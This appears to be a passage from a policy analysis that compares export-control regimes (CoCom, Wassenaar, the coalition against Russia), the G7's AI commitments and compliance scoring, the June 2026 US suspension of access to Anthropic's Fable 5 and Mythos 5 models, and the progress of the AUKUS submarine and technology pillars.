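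Wassenaar members still agree on some changes to their control list. At their December 2025 meeting, they revised entries for lasers, cameras and seabed surveying equipment, and removed some underwater lights and temperature sensors, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). The statement does not mention any new controls on chips or chipmaking equipment.

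### "Wassenaar minus one"

In January 2024, American and European officials discussed a "Wassenaar minus one", meaning cooperation among the members without Russia. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* (2024) sets out three ways to do it. Members could expel Russia, but Wassenaar has no expulsion procedure, and a decision would need Russia's vote. They could found a new regime, but many countries' laws refer to the Wassenaar lists, and European governments worry that a new group would openly target China. Or they could stay in Wassenaar and adopt the blocked controls nationally.

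Governments have mostly chosen national controls. France, the United Kingdom, Canada and several others introduced their own during 2024. In September of that year, the United States published controls on 24 technologies, with a licence exception for countries with equivalent rules. US exporters could ship more freely to those countries, which gave other governments a commercial reason to match the US rules. CSIS counted eleven countries that had adopted or announced similar controls, though not all of them qualified for the exception for every technology.

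The European Union took longer because its common control list normally reflects what the international regimes have agreed, so it needed a legal way to add items that Wassenaar had failed to adopt. In May 2025 the member states formally accepted commitments on such items, which allowed the European Commission to add them. The first additions took effect on 15 November 2025, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, more than three years after the invasion. The United Kingdom scheduled similar entries for the following month.

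In a second round, member states notified the Commission of further commitments on 15 April 2026, and the new list took effect on 20 November, as the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) reports. The list adds equipment for EUV lithography and extends controls to chips with lower total processing performance, a measure of peak computing power. The EU already controlled chips with a score of at least 6,000. It now also controls data-centre chips that score between 1,600 and 6,000 if their performance density, the score divided by the relevant chip area in square millimetres, is at least 5.92. A data-centre chip with a score of 2,400 would need a licence if that area were 400 square millimetres, but not if it were 500.

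These measures give the countries that adopt them similar control lists, but they do not amount to a new regime. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* notes that many of the items had already been proposed and discussed within Wassenaar, so members still use it to prepare controls that it cannot adopt. National authorities still decide on each licence, and two governments can give different answers to the same request. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* (2026) therefore calls for a "CoCom 2.0" for chipmaking equipment, with the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan as members. The Dutch and Japanese rules of 2023 came from separate talks with Washington, also outside Wassenaar.

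### The coalition against Russia

Russia launched its full-scale invasion on 24 February 2022. On the same day the White House announced export controls and said that the European Union, Australia, Japan, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had already told it they planned parallel action. Consultations must have begun before the invasion. Casey puts the eventual number of partners at 37, most of them EU members.

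The coalition had no permanent body and no common procedure for approving sales. The United States applied new licensing requirements to certain goods made abroad and exempted countries that adopted substantially similar restrictions. Joining let a government keep licensing its own industry's exports, some of which would otherwise have needed American licences. This made joining attractive even to governments that doubted how much the controls would achieve.

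Keeping the coalition together has been harder. Hungary's veto delayed the EU's twentieth sanctions package until April 2026, according to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026). SIPRI found that a change in US policy made Western arms embargoes on Russia less coordinated in 2025. The EU has nevertheless continued to add restrictions, placing 15 more Russian entities under stricter export controls in November 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Russia's military suppliers face stricter EU trade restrictions, one entity delisted*).

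The controls appear to have cut direct trade, but this drop is a poor measure of how many chips still reach Russia. Mariani writes in *Export Controls Beyond Security* that EU controls reduced exports to Russia by 54% compared with 2021, but gives no source or separate figure for chips. When a European firm sells a chip to a distributor in a third country, customs data record it as an export to that country, even if the distributor sends it on to Russia. Researchers can look for sudden increases in such exports, but local demand may explain part of any increase, and Russia's own import figures may be incomplete.

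Goods could pass through many countries. CSIS estimates that fewer than 40 countries are willing to enforce strict export controls and that nearly 150 have weak oversight. In June 2026 the EU was considering measures against 20 banks, cryptocurrency firms and oil traders in third countries, and Steptoe also noted concern about Indian exports of dual-use goods to Russia. A coalition that includes most of the original manufacturers can therefore still lose control of goods after the first sale.

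### Comparing the three

| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Coalition against Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 7 at first, 17 at most | 33 at first, now 42 | United States and 37 partners |
| Shared threat | Soviet military power | No named state | Russia's war against Ukraine |
| Veto | Over lists and individual sales | Over lists only | No common veto; EU sanctions need unanimity |
| Speed | List reviews every few years; 18-day target for requests | Up to three years to add a technology | First commitments on the day of the invasion |
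| Duration | 1950–1994 | Since 1996 | Since 2022, with weaker coordination on arms embargoes in 2025 |
| Main leakage | False declarations; suppliers outside the group | Different national licensing decisions | Resale through third countries |

The coalition against Russia was larger than CoCom and formed much more quickly, so small size does not explain its speed. An obvious emergency and prior consultation probably mattered more. The coalition also had fewer negotiating parties than members, because the EU negotiated on behalf of 27 countries.

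These cases also cannot show how much a larger membership weakens commitments. Wassenaar has more members and weaker rules than CoCom, as the theory predicts, but its founders chose those rules just after their common enemy disappeared. CoCom more than doubled in size without giving up its veto over sales. Its list of controlled goods shrank sharply in 1954, the year after Japan, Greece and Turkey joined, but the fighting in Korea had also just ended.

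The evidence on payments and penalties is more consistent. American aid helped establish CoCom, US pressure helped bring about the prosecution of Toshiba Machine, and the United States rewarded states that joined the controls on Russia with exemptions from its licensing. Yet CoCom outlasted most of the aid, which suggests that members also valued the controls or the information about one another. Because the United States led all three cases, they cannot show whether a group without such a powerful member could do the same.

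The effect of the controls is harder still to measure, because it depends on what the Soviet Union or Russia would have bought and what it would have developed for itself without them. One cannot infer this from the number of refused licences or a fall in exports.

The closest Cold War precedent for controls on AI compute involved far fewer states than any of these groups. From 1984, the United States and Japan coordinated controls on supercomputers that went beyond CoCom's rules, and Canada joined later. They could do this without first persuading every other CoCom member. But supercomputers of that period were large and expensive, and few firms could build them, whereas AI chips are much easier to resell.

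## The G7's record on AI, and what compliance scores measure

The G7 mainly produces written promises by leaders, and has nothing like CoCom's control lists or weekly review of sales. Its record therefore depends on whether governments keep those promises. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals based at the University of Toronto, has published annual compliance scores since 1996. A compliance score is an outside rating of whether a state did what it promised at a summit.

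### How the group scores a promise

Analysts first divide the summit documents into separate commitments. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) defines a commitment as a public, collective promise of future action that is precise enough to check. Whether a statement qualifies depends largely on its verb. Coders count "pledge", "agree" and "seek", count "encourage" and "support" only in some contexts, and exclude "welcome" and "urge". A promise to continue an existing policy also counts.

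G7 leaders make far more commitments than volunteers can check for compliance. They made 653 at Hiroshima in 2023 and 469 at Apulia, Italy, in 2024, according to *G7 France*, a volume published for the 2026 summit. They made 148 at Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, and the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) assessed 20 of them.

The research group and partner institutions choose these priority commitments together. They look first for importance and a balance of economic, social and security subjects. They may also consider whether governments could fulfil a commitment within a year and whether reliable information exists. These practical criteria favour commitments such as funding a programme this year over those that would take a decade, such as building a national capacity to test AI models.

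Each member receives +1 for full or nearly full compliance, 0 for work in progress and −1 for failure. A member also gets −1 if analysts search every available source and find no evidence either way. The group averages these ratings and converts the result to a percentage:

percentage = (score + 1) ÷ 2 × 100

The average score for Kananaskis was +0.61, or about 80%. If all eight members (the European Union counts as one) started a programme and none finished it, the score would be 50%, so a score of 80% does not mean that members did 80% of the promised work.

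The analysts are volunteers who work from official documents and news reports. The group invites comments, including on drafts, and can change a score when it receives new evidence. But it keeps all feedback anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether a government argued for a better rating.

Analysts look for new or altered effort after the summit, but they do not have to prove that the summit caused it, so a government that fulfils a promise by chance can still get credit. The actions that count range from an official restating the promise in public to new spending, laws and enforcement. The score does not measure whether these actions solved the problem.

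### The scores for AI and digital commitments

*G7 France* reports that G7 members' compliance has averaged 78% across all subjects over the long run. The 22 digital and AI commitments that Scott reviews in *G7 France* average 74%. That gap is too small to mean much, since it would disappear if members had scored one step higher on about 14 of some 176 individual ratings.

The yearly figures vary more. Digital commitments scored 100% in 2000, 75% in 2018, 72% in 2019, 97% in 2023 and 94% in 2024. *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton 2026) gives 91% for Kananaskis, well above that summit's overall 80%.

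The middle column of the table below shows each member's average rating from van Nieuwstadt and Goheen on the six digital commitments made at Kananaskis.

| Member | Kananaskis, all 20 commitments | Kananaskis, six digital commitments | Long run, 22 digital and AI commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 93% | 100% | 86% |
| European Union | 95% | 100% | 88% |
| France | 73% | 92% | 76% |
| Germany | 78% | 92% | 76% |
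| Italy | 78% | 92% | 51% |
| Japan | 65% | 75% | 71% |
| United Kingdom | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| United States | 73% | 83% | 76% |
| Average | 80% | 91% | 74% |

The eight long-run scores average about 77%, but Scott reports 74%, possibly because that total includes ratings for Russia from before 2014. Differences of a few points between members are therefore not worth interpreting. Even larger differences need careful interpretation, because six commitments are a small sample and a single rating can move a member's score by eight points.

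Of the six digital commitments the group checked, three were about quantum technology, one was about helping poorer countries get online, and two were about spreading the use of AI, in small businesses and in energy systems. None concerned the safety of frontier models. According to Scott, leaders made 70 commitments on digital technology that year, and just over two-thirds of them concerned AI. The group therefore checked two of about 47 AI commitments, and the 91% compliance score is almost no evidence of whether the G7 made AI safer.

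Averages also hide the least compliant member's score, which matters most when success depends on every member complying. At Kananaskis the leaders said they would explore all options to maximise pressure on Russia, including financial sanctions. On that commitment, six members received +1, Japan received 0 and the United States received −1, for an average of 81%. An export control may fail completely if three-quarters of suppliers comply but the largest does the opposite, so the lowest rating would be a better guide in such cases.

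The manual suggests a partial correction: multiplying each member's score by the size of its economy to estimate the possible impact. This gives the United States more weight. But economic size is a poor measure of influence over AI. The Netherlands has a much smaller economy than Italy but a far stronger position in chipmaking equipment.

### Whether high compliance means that the promises were easy

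In 1996 George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that high compliance may be a poor sign of cooperation. States often keep their agreements, they wrote, because the agreements require little that the states would not have done anyway. They defined an agreement's "depth" as how far it moves states from what they would otherwise have done. Deeper agreements give each party more to gain by cheating, so they need stronger enforcement. If enforcement is weak, governments are likely to sign shallow agreements and keep them.

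For example, a government would receive +1 for keeping a promise to maintain a $100 million AI programme that it had already budgeted for, even though it changed nothing. A government that promised to raise a similar programme from $100 million to $200 million, but reached only $170 million, would probably receive 0 for work in progress, despite adding $70 million.

Some of the Kananaskis commitments fit this pattern. One of the AI commitments was to "sustain" investment in programmes that help small businesses adopt AI, which a government could meet by leaving its budget unchanged. All eight members received full marks for strengthening border management, a policy with strong domestic support in most of them. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for a critical minerals market based on common standards, and no member received +1 for it. Keeping that promise required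 the members to produce something together and could have raised costs for their industries.

Downs and colleagues were criticising the work of the lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who held that states generally intend to keep their agreements and that most breaches result from unclear wording, limited capacity or the time that new policies take. On this view, better information and help would improve compliance more than punishment would. The Kananaskis scores offer some support for this, since the average rose from 75% in December 2025 to 80% the following June without anyone imposing a penalty. The manual similarly argues that leaders would be unlikely to spend so much time negotiating promises they did not mean to keep.

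Another reply comes from the earlier illustration, where suppliers without backfill needed only to trust one another. An agreement that provides this trust can change what everyone does without enforcement. High compliance would then be evidence of useful cooperation.

These replies show that high scores can reflect real change, but not that the G7's AI scores do. A score of 91% is consistent with a large effect or with none. To find out which, analysts would have to compare each government's actions with its budgets and bills from before the summit, and with what similar countries outside the G7 did.

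The same problem affects the trend over time. The G8 Research Group's *G7/8 Compliance Assessments, Overall and by Issue, 1996-2002* (2003) gives scores that range from about 56% to 91% when converted to percentages, though the scores for some years covered only six commitments. Every summit from 2021 to 2024 scored at least 90%. Scores may be higher because governments became more reliable or because they learned to promise what they could deliver.

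### The Hiroshima process from 2023 to its reporting framework

The Hiroshima AI Process is the G7's most sustained work on AI risk. Leaders began it in May 2023 under Japan's presidency, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. In October they published principles and a code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. According to *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025), the code asks developers to test for biological threats, invest in cybersecurity and respect intellectual property. It also covers tests of whether a model can copy itself.

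Five months is quick for an agreement of this kind, but much of the content already existed. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, said the code was "built heavily upon" voluntary commitments leading companies had made to the Biden administration. For those companies, it was probably a shallow agreement in Downs and colleagues' sense. The code's main contribution was to extend the same expectations to developers elsewhere, with the backing of all seven governments.

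The code at first had no way to monitor who was following it. The G7 gave the job of monitoring to the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that collects data and develops policy standards. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework, a common questionnaire whose answers it publishes. Twenty organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, submitted reports in the first round that spring.

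Each organisation writes its own report, and nobody outside it has to verify the answers. The reports mostly describe procedures for identifying and testing for risks, protecting models from theft, handling incidents and labelling content made by AI. A reader can learn that a company tests models for dangerous capabilities before release, but usually not how a particular model performed or whether a bad result ever stopped a launch.

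The process doesn't penalize companies that don't report. Customers and regulators can see that a company hasn't reported, which may matter to them when they decide whether to trust it. But the developers other governments would most want to hear from are those that care little about their reputation, and they can ignore the questionnaire.

The compliance scores measure what governments do. A government can earn full marks for promoting the code even if companies in its territory change nothing, so the 97% score for digital commitments made in 2023 is not evidence that developers followed the code.

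### How the agenda changed with the host

The country that holds the G7 presidency hosts that year's summit and shapes its agenda. Under Canada in 2018, leaders adopted a "common vision" for AI that was mostly about growth but encouraged industry to deal with safety, security and misuse. In 2020, G7 countries were among the 15 founding members of the Global Partnership on AI. Japan made advanced AI a main subject in 2023. Italy kept risk on the agenda in 2024. Pope Francis called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons at the Apulia summit, and ministers adopted a plan for safe and trustworthy AI in the workplace.

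The leaders' *Statement on AI for Prosperity*, issued at Kananaskis in 2025 during Canada's second turn as host in this period, did not contain the word "safety". According to Kraus, its main concerns were AI's strain on power grids and the risk that some people would not benefit from the technology. It did not mention deepfake fraud or biological threats. In *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, Shamir and Khullar (2025) list the statement's main initiatives as a "grand challenge" to speed up the use of AI in government and a roadmap for smaller businesses. They thought the G7 could easily have agreed on joint research into evaluations, coordinated disclosure by AI companies and shared intelligence on attacks that use AI.

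*G7 leaders reaffirm support for responsible AI deployment*, by the law firm MLT Aikins, describes the statement more favourably, as a plan for adopting trustworthy AI that balances economic opportunity with ethics and sustainable energy use. A G7 statement also does not have to repeat every earlier one, and the OECD had published the first company reports only two months before. But the leaders did not use the statement to ask more of the companies or to deal with those that had not reported.

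The change of host explains only part of this shift. Kraus gives more weight to Donald Trump's return to the White House in January 2025, because his administration distrusted international AI rules and criticised "vague 'codes of conduct'". France had already joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 in opposing binding EU rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect young companies such as Mistral. Competition with China and industry lobbying also played a part. Hosts, governments and the technology all changed within two years, so nobody can isolate the effect of the G7 presidency.

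In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company gave it only to selected organisations. Kirton writes that it shocked all the G7 leaders by showing how vulnerable their own systems were. The risks of frontier models were back on the agenda by the time France hosted the Evian summit on 15–17 June 2026.

The G7 has a mixed record on long-term work. It has kept AI on its agenda since 2018 and given it far more space than the larger G20, which made only five commitments on AI out of 195 at its November 2025 summit, by the G7 Research Group's count. The Hiroshima code also survived changes of government in several member countries, largely because the OECD took over the routine work. But leaders did not strengthen the code at Kananaskis, and their interest in risk fell and rose with politics and events. This is enough to maintain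 a voluntary questionnaire, but a programme that depended on rising budgets or stricter rules each year would need much steadier support.

### The access directive of June 2026

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, three days before the Evian summit opened, Anthropic received an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered two models, Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, which was not. The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

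Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that the measure was a private letter from the Commerce Department requiring Anthropic to get permission before giving any foreign national access. Kirton calls it an executive order. Most earlier AI controls applied to chips and machines, but this one applied to people using a finished model over the internet. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as an escalation that could require developers to check their users' nationality. The measure also raised the question of whether export control law can be used this way.

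The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. The company said the method it had seen exposed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in this view, and the government did not publish its evidence.

Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, but this gave the United Kingdom no say in the decision. British users lost access along with everyone else. Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries had been using Mythos to search for weaknesses in systems such as hospitals, power grids and water supplies.

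Allied governments raised the matter at the summit's opening dinner on Monday 15 June, mainly with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department had issued the order. According to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*, a Reuters report based on diplomatic sources, they discussed letting "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use the restricted models. Such a scheme would have made access a club good. The same day Reuters reported these talks, Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026) relayed a report that the administration would refuse the allies access.

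On 17 June the leaders issued the joint statement described earlier but did not settle the access scheme. The Straits Times reported that they assigned the study of economic effects to cybersecurity experts, finance officials and regulators.

Executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google joined the leaders for lunch that day. According to Kirton, this was only the second time G7 leaders had met company representatives in a formal summit session, after a meeting with internet executives in 2011. The leaders heard the proposal for a US-led coalition, and Sam Altman of OpenAI urged governments to make the rules themselves: "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine".

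The French president, Emmanuel Macron, appealed to American self-interest. He argued that nobody would buy American AI if they feared Washington could shut it off at any moment, and he expected progress on access within weeks, Japan Today reported. Exclusion could encourage a rival supply, as with other clubs that penalise outsiders, and the European Commission was already planning large computing centres of its own. But Europe had no equally capable model that week, so the threat was distant.

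### How access returned

The United States eased the restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to "trusted" American organisations. A source quoted in the South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) put their number at more than 100. On the same day, OpenAI said it was limiting the launch of GPT-5.6, at the government's request, to a small group of vetted partners.

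The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Fable 5 was available to general users again from the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to vetted American organisations, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026).

The G7 talks do not seem to have produced this result. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the key was convincing White House officials that the models' safeguards would be hard to bypass. Anthropic promised to deter and address security risks and to work with the US government on standards for future models. According to Gokkoyun (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote that the work had ensured "alignment across the US Government" and did not mention allies. He had heard the allies' case in person at Evian, so it may have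 had some influence. But "trusted" access went to American organisations first, which is not what the allies had asked for.

No G7 government appears to have announced a trusted-partners scheme by early December 2026. Lifting the controls on Fable 5 removed the most urgent reason for one but left allies without a guarantee against another order. In November Macron took up AI safety through the Paris Call, which is also open to states outside the G7.

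### How fast the G7 reacted

G7 ministers and diplomats discussed the problem within three days, and leaders issued a statement within five. A broad forum would probably have needed longer just to agree on a meeting. But the statement did not restore anyone's access or set a deadline for doing so. A stricter test is how soon the affected states acted together, and they took no joint action through the G7.

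The order also came just before a scheduled summit that Lutnick attended, which made the group look more effective than it would have at another time. If the letter had arrived in August, the allies would have had to make their case through embassies and telephone calls, and the subject might have taken much longer to reach the leaders.

The Evian case was also unusual because a member of the group had caused the emergency. The G7 decides by consensus, so the other members could only try to persuade the United States. A dangerous flaw in a model, or an attack by an outside state, would give all seven governments more reason to act together. G7 leaders made 107 commitments on Ukraine in 2022, after Russia's invasion, according to *G7 France*. The Evian case is therefore weak evidence about how the G7 would handle a threat that all its members wanted to stop. It is better evidence about access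 to American models, for which the other six governments depend on decisions the United States can make alone and overnight.

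## AUKUS as a test of long-term technology cooperation

The members of AUKUS, the defence partnership that Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States announced in September 2021, have published delivery dates and sums of money, so their progress is easier to check than progress on a G7 summit promise. Under Pillar 1, Australia will acquire nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar 2 is joint work on other military technology. Its eight working groups cover subjects such as AI and autonomy, quantum science, cyber operations and hypersonic weapons, according to *Chapter 4* of an Australian parliamentary committee report.

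### The submarine schedule

Before AUKUS, the United States had shared its naval nuclear propulsion technology only with the United Kingdom, starting in 1958. It had reportedly refused to share it with France, Italy, the Netherlands, Japan and Australia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026).

The three governments published their plan, the "Optimal Pathway", in March 2023. American and British submarines would first rotate through HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth. The United States would then sell Australia three Virginia-class submarines, and up to two more if needed. Meanwhile, the United Kingdom and Australia would design a new class, SSN-AUKUS, using American technology, and each would build its own. Australia would have eight nuclear-powered submarines by the mid-2050s. The Taipei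 Times (2025) reported that the deal could cost Australia up to US$235 billion over 30 years.

| Promise | Target | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines rotate through HMAS Stirling | From 2027 | First US submarine named; due to start at the end of 2027 |
| First and second Virginia-class sales | 2032 and 2035 | Dates unchanged |
| Third Virginia-class sale | 2038 | Date unchanged, but a used submarine replaces a new one |
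| First British-built SSN-AUKUS | Late 2030s | Production due to start in 2027 |
| First Australian-built SSN-AUKUS | Early 2040s | Australia has committed a first A$3.9 billion to the construction yard |
| Australian payments to US shipyards | $2 billion by the end of 2025, then $1 billion over ten years | About $2 billion paid by January 2026 |

The submarine rotations are the nearest target. In October 2026 the Pentagon chose the USS Colorado as the first submarine for the rotational force (Ceder (2026), *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). It arrived in Australia that month for maintenance and should return at the end of 2027 to begin the first rotation, according to UA.News' *Rear Adm. Cavano*. In November 2025, another US submarine had completed the first maintenance period in Australia without a US support ship (Calingo (2026), *U.S. Submarine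 Maintenance Period Demonstrates Forward Sustainment in Australia*).

The later targets depend on shipyards that are already behind. The Congressional Research Service found that American yards have built about 1.1 to 1.2 Virginia-class submarines a year since 2022. The US Navy wants 2.33 a year to meet its own needs and replace the submarines it sells. The Congressional Budget Office expects the sales to reduce the total years of service the US fleet gets from its submarines, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Details Downsides Of AUKUS Sub Sales*.

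British industry has similar trouble. Government assessors gave a red rating to the programme that makes reactor cores for British submarines, meaning that successful delivery appears unachievable without major changes. That rating used data from March 2024, and the government has since committed £6 billion to submarine building. In September 2026 it confirmed that SSN-AUKUS production would start the following year (Thomas, 2026, *UK confirms SSN-AUKUS will start production in 2027*). But the House of Commons Defence Committee's *8th Report* (2026) found that investment in the Barrow shipyard, the only one in Britain that builds submarines, had already slipped. The committee's chair also called the availability of existing submarines "critically low" in the committee's announcement, *AUKUS*.

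### The Pentagon review and the revised plan

In June 2025, five months after Donald Trump returned to office, the Pentagon began a review of Pillar 1. Australia made its second payment, $525 million, during the review. By early December the administration had publicly endorsed AUKUS, and the three defence ministers declared that they would move "full steam ahead" (Australian Department of Defence, *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting*, 2025).

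The Pentagon did not publish the findings of its AUKUS review. According to an Australian press report cited by the Congressional Research Service, officials had to rewrite the first version to match Trump's enthusiasm for the deal. If so, the outcome reflects Trump's preference more than the strength of the case for AUKUS. Britain has not published Sir Stephen Lovegrove's review either. In May 2026, ministers answered a request for disclosure by pointing to his public appearances, and said the actions resulting from the review were complete or well under way (Parallel Parliament, *AUKUS*).

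On 30 May 2026, the ministers announced that Australia would acquire three submarines already in US service. The 2023 plan had included one new submarine. In a statement reproduced in Naval News' *AUKUS Partners Announce Changes To Submarine Agreement* (2026), they said the change was meant to simplify supply chains, operation and maintenance, and to keep costs down.

Buying a used third submarine instead of a new one means American yards don't have to build one for Australia, but Australia gets fewer years of service from it. A new submarine should last 33 years, while a used one would have about 23 left, according to the United States Studies Centre in Sydney. The third submarine could therefore retire around 2061 instead of 2071, leaving Australia ten fewer years to absorb any delay to SSN-AUKUS. The centre's analysts say the option to buy two more remains, though the ministers' statement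 did not mention it.

### How the three countries changed their export laws

*U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that joint weapons development under Pillar 2 may require the United States to transfer defence equipment and information to its partners. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) normally require a government licence for such transfers. The AUKUS members removed much of that requirement in four steps.

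1. In December 2023 Congress authorised an exemption for Australia and the United Kingdom, on two conditions. Each had to have export controls comparable to American ones, and each had to give the United States a comparable exemption in return.
2. Australia amended its law in March 2024. Among other changes, it became an offence in many cases to pass controlled technology to a foreign national inside Australia without a permit.
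3. On 16 August 2024 the British government published an open general licence, a standing permission that covers many exports to the other two countries, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2024).
4. The US State Department certified that both partners met the conditions, and the American exemption took effect on 1 September 2024.

The legal change came just over eight months after the American law and almost three years after the announcement of AUKUS. That is fast for three legislatures and export bureaucracies, but slow compared with the pace of AI development.

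The exemption applies only if exporters and recipients belong to a community of authorised users and the goods are not on a list of excluded technologies. The list has covered much missile technology, although hypersonic weapons are one of Pillar 2's subjects. In May 2026 the ministers promised "expeditious and practical steps" to shorten the list.

Australia tightened control over dealings with other countries in exchange for easier trade with two allies. A university laboratory with foreign staff may now need permits for work that it could once do without them. The United States offered a similar deal to states that joined the controls on Russia.

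There is little evidence of how much the reforms are used. Ward & Berry's *AUKUS Updates and Opportunities*, a law firm's guide, says that more than 80% of US exports to Australia under the Export Administration Regulations can now go without a licence. Those regulations mainly cover civilian goods with possible military uses, so the figure shows how much of that trade qualifies but does not measure ITAR trade or any new cooperation that followed. The Defence Committee found that British companies, particularly smaller ones, needed to make more use of the reforms. Australian and American officials evidently saw room for greater use too, since in February 2026 they exchanged letters confirming that they would "maximize use" of the available exemptions, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Utilising licence free environment to support projects under AUKUS* (2026).

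### What Pillar 2 has tested and fielded

The first joint AI trial took place at Upavon in southern England in April 2023, with more than 70 military and civilian staff and contractors. Drones and ground vehicles from the three countries operated as a swarm to detect and track military targets. The teams exchanged AI models and retrained them during flight. In South Australia later that year, the partners tested whether robotic vehicles could keep working under electronic attack and interference with satellite navigation.

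These trials showed that the three forces could share AI software and operate their machines together, but they were demonstrations and did not equip military units with the technology. The closest thing to a fielded AI product was a plan, announced in December 2023, to put shared algorithms on P-8A patrol aircraft so that each country could process data from the others' sonobuoys, which are floating submarine detectors. It is unclear from public statements how much crews now rely on these algorithms.

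Pillar 2 had no flagship project until 30 May 2026, more than four and a half years after the launch of AUKUS. The first "signature project" will develop sensors, weapons and supporting systems for uncrewed underwater vehicles, with deliveries from 2027. Each country will start with its own equipment that the others can also use, and joint development will follow, according to ExecutiveGov's *AUKUS Partners Advance Submarine Program, Launch First Pillar II Signature Project*.

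On 13 September, the American and British navies launched an unarmed torpedo from Excalibur, a British uncrewed submarine, off Scotland. The United States and Australia had developed the torpedo together, so all three countries had contributed (Rafidiarimanda, 2026, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*). In October, the three navies tested more than 40 technologies at the Maritime Big Play exercise in California. Afterwards, Britain announced that it would lead work on three payloads, including a sonar and a sensor for hunting submarines. All three should be available from 2027 (Ministry of Defence, *UK sets pace on new undersea sensors to detect threats*).

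Therefore, none of the signature project's equipment was due to be in service by the end of 2026. The project concerns underwater drones more than AI, and it leaves open who will pay for the rest of the AI work.

### Why the two pillars have fared differently

The same three governments run both pillars, so the number of members cannot explain why Pillar 1 has advanced further than Pillar 2. Pillar 1 has a customer (the Australian navy), a schedule, a budget and specific shipyards. For most of its existence, Pillar 2 had only a list of promising technologies.

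The sums also differ greatly. The parliamentary committee found that Australia's published defence investment plan for the decade to 2033–34 gives no figure for Pillar 2 spending. In July 2026 the Australian government awarded A$6.2 million to three companies under a Pillar 2 innovation challenge, according to Australian Defence Magazine's *AUKUS Pillar 2 Challenge winners announced* (2026). The British round of the same challenge awarded £3 million to four companies, according to the UK government's *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership*. The signature project is larger, with a British share of £150 million and an undisclosed total budget, according to *Блок AUKUS объявил о первом приоритетном проекте в рамках программы Pillar II*, from the Russian trade publication ЦАМТО.

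Luke Pollard, the British minister responsible, accepted that Pillar 2 lacks Pillar 1's clarity, but told the Defence Committee that this reflected the complexity of new technology, not poor management. Its members replied that the lack of focus prevented accountability, UK Defence Journal reported. The committee concluded that progress had been "inadequate" and that Pillar 2 was "rapidly losing credibility". It recommended adding no new partners until the existing three had something tangible to show.

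Pollard has a point about AI, because a system specified in 2023 may be obsolete before anyone buys it, whereas a navy can specify a submarine decades ahead. A fixed list of products would therefore be the wrong plan. A proposal by Bryce Barros, published in the Australian think tank ASPI's *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), partly gets around this by keeping the customer and the problem the same while the technology changes. The partners would start from a military problem that all three forces share, see whether existing equipment or tactics can solve it, and direct experiments only at what remains. They would judge success by how well the result meets the agreed need and how quickly it reaches users, not by the number of trials.

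### Whether the commitments will last

AUKUS has so far survived changes of governing party in all three countries. Several things make withdrawal difficult. The trilateral treaty on naval nuclear propulsion came into force in January 2025, just before Trump's inauguration. Australian sailors already train with American crews, and Australia plans to spend up to A$8 billion on facilities at HMAS Stirling. The partnership also has organised supporters in Congress, including an AUKUS Working Group, as Tupuola (2026) notes in *U.S.-Australia Relations*.

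These ties do not bind the members equally. Australia's payments to American shipyards are reportedly non-refundable, which gives Australia a reason to stay, but the United States would owe no refund if it left. Under the 2023 law, the president must certify to Congress before a sale that it will not degrade American undersea capabilities. The sales planned for 2032, 2035 and 2038 fall in three different presidential terms, so no one now in office can promise any of them, and the slow American build rate could give a future president a reason to refuse.

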